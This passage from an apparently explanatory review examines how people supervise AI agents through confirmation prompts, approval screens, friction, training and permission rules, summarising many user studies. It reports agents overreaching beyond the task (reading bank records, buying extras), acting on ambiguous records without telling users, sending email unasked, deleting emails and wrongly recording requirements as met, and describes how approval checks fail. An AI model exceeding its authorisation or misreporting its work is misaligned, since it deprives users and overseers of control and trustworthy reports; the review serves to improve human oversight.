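When people correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that they accepted all 24 right answers with the new display, compared with 22 with the old one. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose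 from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale.

The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Hossain and colleagues' screen instead uses an independent record and doesn't give a verdict. Their participants' confidence matched their accuracy better with the linked screen than with the others. But they were approving actions, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants were judging finished answers, and neither experiment isolated the effect of ticks.

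People can be overconfident even after some checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such faults, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

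In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the supplied tests, but in 23 of those the checks were generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given. One faulty program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning an example without a refund couldn't expose that fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

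An approval screen showing "All tests passed" could therefore encourage the same mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems should explain what passing the tests establishes and point out untested requirements. For the manager, "Price not compared with the price list" would be more useful than a tick next to "Email checked".

Tone can matter as well as content. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in AI reasoning about moral situations, then showed it to 800 people. A confident tone made people scrutinize the reasoning less, though their stated trust stayed largely the same. People also tended to trust reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, even if it was flawed.

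Better displays can help people understand what an agent did. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered questions about ten recorded coding sessions faster and more accurately with a redesigned visual trace than with the coding tool's own log. Some of the questions were about where an error was or what had caused it, so participants knew there was an error to find, which someone approving an agent's request usually doesn't know.

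### Watching an agent use a screen

Supervisors can also watch the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, with 22 people and 16 kinds of dark pattern. A dark pattern is a web design that manipulates users, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording to consider a step, approve by letting it continue, or object by skipping it.

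People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% as supervisors, averaged over the 16 kinds. For the ticked boxes, the rate rose from 33% to 80%. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. With about 11 people per task in each condition, the difference on any single task could be due to chance.

The supervisors often succeeded by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This protected them even if they hadn't spotted the manipulation. But every task contained a manipulation, so the experiment can't show how often such cautious supervisors would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

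Supervisors also noticed less of what was on the page. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, sometimes missing steps. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

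Confirmation steps have this problem too, because a prompt to buy one product draws attention away from the others. The approver may check the price and delivery address without learning that a cheaper version was on the same page. One participant wanted the agent to present its top three choices before asking for confirmation. That would add a little reading but let the approver judge the agent's choice as well as the purchase.

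## Does making people think before they accept help?

Showing the price in the email next to the price in the list helps only if the manager compares the two. A source label displays a notice, which the manager may miss. An ordinary confirmation step stops the process until the manager clicks. A system can also make the manager do some work before the "send" button becomes active, such as entering the price the customer should pay. Designers call this deliberately added effort "friction".

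Most experiments on friction involve people who answer questions or write text with an AI's help, not people who supervise agents. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested remedies for over-reliance in decision tasks with right and wrong answers, and less often in tools people use to get work done.

### From notices to barriers

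Web browsers moved from notices to barriers in the 2000s, when security researchers found that people overlooked warnings that didn't interrupt them. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared notices with barriers by testing 60 people who believed they were taking part in a shopping study. They bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them an email that pretended to be from the shop and linked to a fake login page.

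| Browser's response to the fake page | People | Entered personal information |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive warning | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, blocking warning | 20 | 9 |
| Firefox, blocking warning | 20 | 0 |

The passive warning was a small box that people could only dismiss. It took up to five seconds to appear, and if someone was already typing, their keystrokes closed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once for this reason. An agent's prompt could fail in the same way if it treats the Enter key as approval. The blocking warnings made people choose whether to leave or continue before they could use the page.

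Blocking the page made some people check it. Eleven Firefox users went back to the email or looked at the web address, and several noticed that the address was wrong. But three people who saw Internet Explorer's blocking warning checked and were wrongly reassured, one of them because "amazonaccounts.com" looked genuine. Others were safe without checking. Two people closed the warning unread and clicked the link again four or five times before giving up, convinced that the site was broken.

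Those two were safe because closing the window kept them off the page. An agent can copy this by treating a closed prompt as a refusal. However, the browsers in Egelman and colleagues' study blocked only fraudulent pages, so the study couldn't measure how often people turned back from good ones. If people closed an agent's prompt without reading it, the agent would also stop actions they wanted.

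The two blocking warnings also performed very differently. Internet Explorer's resembled its warning for expired certificates, and half the people who saw it said they recognised it. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it, as research on habituation would predict. People were grouped by the browser they already used, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But a blocking warning clearly doesn't guarantee that people will think about what it blocks.

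### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is a way to make people reason about a decision as they make it. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor's first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions and correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

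Three designs used cognitive forcing. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they chose an answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Buçinca and colleagues compared these with two designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

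| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points. The published averages imply that acceptance of correct suggestions fell less, from about 72% when suggestions appeared immediately to about 67% with cognitive forcing. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong suggestions therefore grew from roughly 8 points to 19. This is one of the better results for any remedy, because people became more selective as well as warier. But they still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions, and where the AI was wrong they did much worse than people without an AI.

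The benefit disappeared when Buçinca and colleagues counted both choices, the ingredient to remove and its replacement. People gave the best answer 33% of the time with cognitive forcing and 35% without it. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and liked least. This finding rests on correlations across participants, though it is often cited as a trade-off between safety and comfort. Average ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower with cognitive forcing, and neither difference was statistically significant. People did rate the forcing designs as more complex.

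Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. Cognitive forcing cut acceptance of the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57% among people with a high need for cognition, and from 50% to 37% among those with a low need, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing gives the most help to people who already do well. That may be true of overall performance, where the high group was far ahead, but the high group also accepted the AI's mistakes more often without forcing, so it had more room to improve.

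Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some studies found forcing made automation bias worse.

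### Disclaimers, doubts and hints

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people consider a language model's advice more carefully. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged. The others saw one of three versions:

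- a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice
- highlighting on the words the model was least certain about
- reasoning that left out the final answer, so they had to work it out

These changes reduced over-reliance, but people also made less use of good advice. In general, they became no better at relying on the model only when it was right. The disclaimer improved this on the logic questions but not on the jars. Leaving out the answer encouraged people to trust their own judgement, but they took significantly longer. The highlighting had the least effect on reliance and lowered people's opinion of the advice.

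In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Asking people "Are you sure?" would therefore not reliably separate good decisions from bad ones. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment didn't test whether doing so helps. With that step in place, adding a disclaimer or highlighting to the advice, or leaving the answer out of it, usually didn't make people more selective about following it.

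Expressions of doubt can be more useful than a fixed disclaimer because they can vary from one output to the next. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to over-rely on incorrect answers, although the effect depended on the wording. Such phrases help people tell right outputs from wrong ones only if the model uses them mainly when it is wrong. An agent that has swapped two digits in an amount may not detect the error, and would present €12,400 as confidently as the customer's name.

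### Questions about an agent's plan

Designers can also add friction when people review an agent's plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing essential step, that carried over into the draft.

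Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. Those two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked. The control group wrongly rejected good work most often and the assumptions group least often, though those differences could be due to chance. All four groups reported similar workloads. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so a designer who asks users which step they prefer could choose the worse one.

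The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, GPT-4o wrote answer options specific to each step for the assumptions question, while the what-if question used a fixed template. People in the assumptions group therefore received extra information about the plan, which might have helped them without making them think more. Second, when Ghosh and colleagues ran a statistical model that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the groups ranked in the reverse order from the raw results. In the same model, people were more accurate on the faulty plans, although in the raw results they were less accurate. A mix-up between accurate and inaccurate answers in the model could explain both reversals, but the paper doesn't report one. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

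### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

People can also satisfy a demand for effort without thinking. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short opinion pieces with six deliberately awkward chatbots, with an ordinary one, and without AI. One awkward chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, and another made people draft their own answer before it replied. A third hid its reply unless the user held down four keys, and a fourth hid its reply every 15 seconds until the user reopened it. The fifth gave only one sentence at a time, and the sixth answered only with questions.

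All six awkward chatbots took longer to use than the ordinary one, which people used for an average of 3.15 minutes per piece. The 20-word minimum more than doubled that time. On average, all six also took longer than writing without AI, so the friction cancelled any time the AI might have saved.

In return, people felt more ownership of what they wrote, and with most of the designs they remembered more of it. Recall scores averaged 0.38 out of 1 with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with the one that only asked questions and 0.88 when people wrote alone. Chen and Gero planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether people accepted fewer wrong outputs. Better recall doesn't settle that, because people can remember a false claim well and still believe it.

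Some participants got around the requirements. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, even though the software was meant to reject padding. Another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Requiring a reason for approving an agent's action invites the same behaviour. If the manager has to type ten words before sending each email, the log will soon fill with entries like "checked and looks fine to send to the customer now", whether or not anyone has opened the price list.

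People objected least when the effort felt like part of the task. Drafting an answer first raised frustration less than a third as much as the 20-word minimum did. One participant called the minimum a bad trade because it meant supplying "100 words to get back 50 words".

### Lessons about AI

If training worked, it would be more convenient than friction, because people could learn once to be careful and then work without interruptions. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. About half read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The rest read a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it well. The longer text took an average of 3.4 more minutes to read.

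Every student then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

| | Introduction only | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Discrimination | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |
| Average time to decide | 1.64 minutes | 1.56 minutes |

The small drop in how often students accepted wrong advice could easily be chance, but the larger drop in how often they accepted correct advice was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them check more, since they took no longer to decide. With so few students, the exact figures are uncertain. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who read the text in under 30 seconds, which probably makes the lesson look more effective than it would be in a classroom.

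Students who avoided over-trust by rejecting a wrong solution often still didn't find the right answer. They rejected wrong solutions 69 times, then got the puzzle wrong themselves in 47 of those cases. An agent's user can also refuse an action without knowing what to do instead, although refusing to let it delete a database is useful even then.

In a study by Peters and Scharlau, described by the German research centre TRR 318, participants classified images with advice from an AI that became less reliable as the experiment went on. Urging them to distrust the AI also didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

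Longer or more practical teaching may do better. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* describes a study of 116 middle-school pupils, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. They learned how language models work and fail, and practical habits such as adding context and asking follow-up questions. Those pupils judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct, and 59% asked follow-up questions to get better responses, compared with 28% of the others. The workshop was far longer than the Estonian lesson, and it taught pupils something to do when they had doubts. How confident pupils felt about AI didn't predict how well they used it.

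Even brief teaching might help people decide when to use AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less inclined to ask it about higher-risk problems without putting them off lower-risk ones. The Estonian lesson did not produce this selective caution. However, the Australian trial measured what people said they would do, and choosing which questions to ask is easier than spotting a wrong answer.

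### When effort turns into checking

The time people spend on an answer is, by itself, a poor sign that they are checking it. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but students who took longer over right solutions also rejected more of them. Some of the slower students may have found the puzzles harder. But a delay that made people more hesitant in general would produce the same pattern, and would stop good emails as well as bad ones.

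Motivation isn't enough either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy among those using the AI from 9% to 16%, while people without the AI reached 27%. A larger payment did work in the maze experiments described earlier, but effort helps most when people have something to check the output against, and a difficult factual question may be much harder to check than a maze.

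Which choice takes more effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A prompt that lets people approve with one click but requires a written explanation for a refusal would therefore push them towards approval. So would an agent that makes the manager rewrite the whole email to change one number.

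The manager's email shows how much depends on what the work consists of. Suppose the software won't send the email until the manager types something:

| What the manager must type | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| The word "SEND" | An accidental click |
| The price shown in the draft | Little, because the manager can copy €12,400 |
| The price the customer should pay, before seeing the draft | The swapped digits, if the manager looks up or remembers €14,200 |

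The last version uses the idea of deciding first, but only for a single figure, because writing the whole email first would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The software could compare the two prices and point out the difference, so the manager wouldn't have to notice it. None of the experiments above tested this design on an agent's actions. It would be unnecessary if the software could read the right price from the list itself, and most useful where only the manager knows the right price, for example after agreeing a discount by phone.

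### Friction that people switch off

Even a well-designed safeguard has no effect once users turn it off. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that people may resist systems that use cognitive forcing and choose easier ones. Users of coding agents already do something similar when they switch to modes that skip permission checks. People can also leave a safeguard on but defeat its purpose, like the participant who padded prompts with repeated letters.

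Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing people to think only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking 1,000 actions would take more than eight hours. Checking only the irreversible ones, about 0.8% in the Anthropic sample mentioned earlier, would mean eight checks and take four minutes. Users would have less reason to switch off a safeguard that takes so little time, and less opportunity to get used to it.

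The experiments give only indirect support for this answer. Buçinca and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes and Chen and Gero's about an hour, so neither could show whether people would still put in real effort after months of rare but demanding checks. The approach also assumes the system can pick out the cases that need thought. A system that relies on the agent's own uncertainty will miss the agent's confident mistakes. Checking whether an action can be undone will catch the €12,400 email, but a manager who sends price quotes all day will face the demanding check every few minutes.

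## When should an agent ask, and who should decide?

Even when designers save demanding checks for the riskiest actions, they must still choose where in a long task the agent should stop, and whether a person, a second model or a preset rule decides what happens next. Most of the evidence comes from people supervising agents, usually in simulations where they had nothing to lose.

### The cost of checking late

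Suppose the manager gives the agent the whole contract renewal, which takes 20 steps, from finding last year's contract to emailing the new price. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes all 20 steps without an error about 36% of the time (0.95^20). It completes five steps without an error about 77% of the time.

A manager who checks only at the end would therefore find a mistake in nearly two out of three tasks. The manager might have to search all 20 steps for it, and the agent would have to redo every step after it. Checking every five steps limits the search and the wasted work, but it interrupts the manager four times instead of once.

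In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) turn this trade-off into a formula. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, people usually went through four stages: they checked whether the result was right, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

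The formula adds up the time these stages are likely to take. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If each kind of work always takes the same time, the expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(none) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

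- *c* is the time the user needs to confirm a result
- *d* is the time to inspect one step while looking for the error
- *f* is the time to explain the correction
- *r* is the time the agent needs to redo one step
- *P*(none) is the chance that the stretch contains no error
- *P*(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at step *m*
- *V* is the lowest expected time to finish from a given verified step.

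A computer works backwards from the last step to find the best next check for each starting point. The calculation can leave out *f*, because the user has to explain each correction no matter when the error is discovered.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Suppose the user has verified the first three steps. With a single check at the end, the calculation goes like this:

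1. The check itself takes 1 unit.
2. There is a 15% chance that step 4 is wrong. The user then spends 1 unit finding the error, the agent spends 2 redoing both steps, and the user is back at the starting point.
3. There is a 12.75% chance that step 4 is right and step 5 is wrong. Finding the error takes 2 units and redoing the step takes 1. Finishing from step 4 then takes another 1.53 on average.

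The total is about 2.4 units, compared with about 3.0 if the user also checks after step 4, so the extra check isn't worth it. The early steps are less reliable, which justifies more checking there. Starting from step 1, Zhou and colleagues' schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Working through the published formula by hand gives a schedule without the check after step 3, so the exact schedule is less certain than the general pattern.

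In the model, every result is clearly right or wrong, one error spoils all later steps, and users don't know the task well enough to jump straight to the mistake. Users also never miss an error when they check. This last assumption is hard to reconcile with the evidence on confirmation prompts, including the 1,053 testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Even in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 runs.

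### Saving time and preventing harm

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person supervised each kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with checks at the scheduled points. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, and 81% of participants preferred them.

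Most of the time saved came from cases where the agent went wrong near the start. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% in those cases and by about 2% when the error came in the middle. When the error came late, they added 4.5%.

The average probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. Based on the study's reliability figures, the agent would finish about a third of such tasks without an error, and extra checks on those tasks would only add time. Better agents would need fewer checks. In a simulation with 16 steps, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, when it was right 99% of the time.

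That single check would save the manager time but might not prevent any harm. If the agent sends the email at step 12, a check after step 16 comes too late, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula counts only time. They suggest adding money and risk to the formula, and studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent is.

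The earlier formula for deciding whether to ask shows why a fixed check can make sense. Suppose the agent gets the price wrong in only one of every 100 emails, each wrong price costs €1,800, and the manager notices only one wrong price in ten. A check would still save an average of €1.80 per email, nine times the assumed 20-cent cost of an interruption. The time-saving schedule suits the steps before the email better, because the agent can redo them.

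### Looking before asking

An agent can also reduce interruptions by answering some questions for itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent should look when a search can settle a doubt and ask the user when no search can. For example, "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that only one reservation fits. The agent may cancel it in any of three situations:

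- It has seen that only one reservation fits.
- The user has said which one to cancel.
- The agent can undo the cancellation and tells the user about the doubt while there is still time.

By this standard, an agent should ask the manager whether they agreed a discount by phone, because no file records it. The agent can check whether €12,400 is the list price by opening the price list again, so it shouldn't ask the manager about that.

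Zhao and colleagues tested agents rather than people. In one test, the search showed one matching record and a note that there were two. Of 36 older agents, 23 acted on the visible record in more than half of their runs. When the search showed both records, only 6 did. The newest Claude and GPT models, tested in October 2026, always opened the second record and then never acted without asking.

But even the newest models acted in at least 93% of runs when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another. An agent can't ask which Sophia Silva the user means if it has no reason to suspect there are two. Part of the remedy is therefore for the search tool to list every match.

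To get agents to ask more often, Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search results included a note about a second record, the instruction cut the share of runs in which the older agents acted from 54% to 9%. But it also made most of them much less likely to act when only one record matched and there was nothing to ask about.

Users can undo a mistake in time only if they know about it, but making an action reversible didn't lead agents to keep users informed either. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a way to restore what they had changed. Agents that had held back before became more willing to act, but 11 of the 12 that acted despite a second match told the user about that match in at most half of those runs.

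### What people want an agent to ask about

People who use agents seem to care a lot about whether they can undo an action. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

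| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted it to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask before sending the email far more than before any other task, although the assignment had higher stakes. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One acknowledged telling it to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review.

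Pochampally and colleagues conclude that an action's irreversibility and visibility to other people matter, rather than its stakes alone. Their comparison can't isolate irreversibility, because their design also lists the assignment task as irreversible. In that task, however, the agent only recommended a file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. The students may have been reacting to whether the agent acted or only advised.

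The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some students may have wanted a check because the draft was worse. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and their version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview. The study is reasonable evidence that people want a chance to stop an email before it goes out, but weaker evidence about which feature of the email makes them want it.

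Larger surveys are consistent with this. Of the software practitioners who answered the permission questions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% said they more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. Only 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred the agent to ask each time.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents in daily life and work. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel than tasks involving their health. In written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say. So someone might be happy for an agent to write an email but want to approve it before it is sent.

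These answers show when people want a say. They don't show whether people would refuse the right actions when the agent asked.

### Approval, automated review and standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the task and 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

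The participants used three systems:

- In the first, they approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a model reviewed each action, let 8 go ahead and passed 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- In the third, they set standing rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these four categories went ahead without asking.

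| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The rules cut the number of prompts, but once Yan counted the time people spent setting the rules, they didn't reliably save time compared with approving every action.

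When people were asked to approve each action, they let 94.1% of the required ones go ahead, so they weren't gaining this protection by refusing everything. With automated review, 96.9% of required actions went ahead. Discrimination was therefore about 54 points when people approved each action and 51 with automated review. With standing rules, it can't have exceeded 40 points, even if every required action went ahead.

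### How far to trust the comparison

A study that makes many comparisons is likely to find some differences by chance, so Yan applied a strict correction for six comparisons. The gap between standing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant (*p* = 0.009), but the gap between standing rules and automated review was no longer significant (*p* = 0.068).

Another concern is that Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, then recruited more people only for the standing rules because that group was small. Without these late recruits, standing rules still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving everything and 19.0 points less than automated review.

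But that first wave had 34 people approving everything, 44 with automated review and only 16 with standing rules. If the software assigned people evenly, a split this uneven would be unlikely to happen by chance. More people may have quit the version with rules, and those who finished it may have differed from the people in the other groups.

The session took about 11 minutes, and the assistant had no access to anyone's real money or messages. People might refuse more often if an agent asked to read their own bank transactions. They may refuse less often after weeks of repetition, but 18 prompts are too few to show that.

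### Choosing "ask" and then saying yes

Standing rules are supposed to settle decisions in advance, but most of these rules didn't. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Across the 35 participants there were 245 cases of overreach:

| Rule that applied | Cases of overreach | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 |
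| Never | 31 | 0 |

People approved 66.8% of the overreach that the assistant asked about, so nine-tenths of the overreach that occurred went ahead because someone had just approved it.

Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask". It may have seemed the safe choice because they didn't know what the assistant would propose. Every request for private information that day turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything useful.

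It is less clear why they approved so much more than the other groups, who approved 40.3% and 46.1% of the same actions. The strictest people may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, but that can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the blocking rate includes everything their rules stopped. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

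Participants reported feeling in control whichever of the three systems they used, and the ratings didn't differ reliably between systems. A company that asked customers only whether they felt in control would have missed the difference in protection.

### Fewer prompts, similar answers

Yan's results give little sign that people look harder when an agent asks only about suspicious actions, as critics of frequent prompts hope they will. With automated review, 7 of the 10 prompts were for overreach, compared with 7 of 18 when people were asked about every action. The instructions also said that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, so the prompt itself was a warning. People with automated review still approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the 40.3% among those who saw every action.

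The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that flagged prompts made people more careless. In a short session, asking less often didn't noticeably make people stricter. It might still help over a working day, which the study didn't test, because someone who sees ten prompts may stay more alert than someone who sees hundreds.

Automated review might have protected people better if it had blocked the actions it flagged instead of asking about them. It would have stopped all 7 cases of overreach and allowed 8 of the 11 required actions, for a discrimination of about 73 points instead of 51. But it would not have booked the airport ride the user had asked for. Claude Code's auto mode blocks first, although it misses some overreach. Yan's reviewer missed none, but it reviewed actions from only one scripted day.

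### When overreach is welcome

People may have wanted some of the actions that Yan counted as overreach. The task didn't include calling the airport to confirm the flight, but a helpful human assistant might do that without being told. Among people who were asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call, as did 84% of those with automated review and everyone whose rules led the assistant to ask.

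Leaving out the call lowers the approval rates for overreach to 32% when people had to approve everything, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules. The order of the three systems stays the same, so the call doesn't explain the result. But if people were also glad to have the travel insurance or the lounge pass, some of these approvals were good decisions, and the study overstates how often people failed to protect themselves.

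Some evidence suggests that people didn't always want the overreaching actions they approved. Before the task, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts were for actions that the person had earlier said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them. They might have changed their minds when they saw a specific request, or gone along with it anyway. At the end, Yan asked whether participants were fine with each action that had gone ahead, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

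The approvals also only partly support the idea that irreversible, visible actions make people cautious. Consistent with that idea, people refused the public post about their travels most often. But they approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet about as often as the reading of bank transactions, and they welcomed the call to the airport, although another person would hear it and it couldn't be undone. An action's purpose seems to matter as well as whether it can be undone.

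Narrower rules could reflect that. "Never post publicly" is easier to commit to than "never send or publish anything", which would also block an invitation to a colleague. Yan suggests that a system could notice repeated approvals, such as messages to the same recipient, and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. About a third of its respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

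Yan also suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it. For reversible actions, a short countdown could let the agent continue unless the user cancels. This study provides no evidence for either idea, and a countdown would protect only people who were watching.

### Who is responsible after the click

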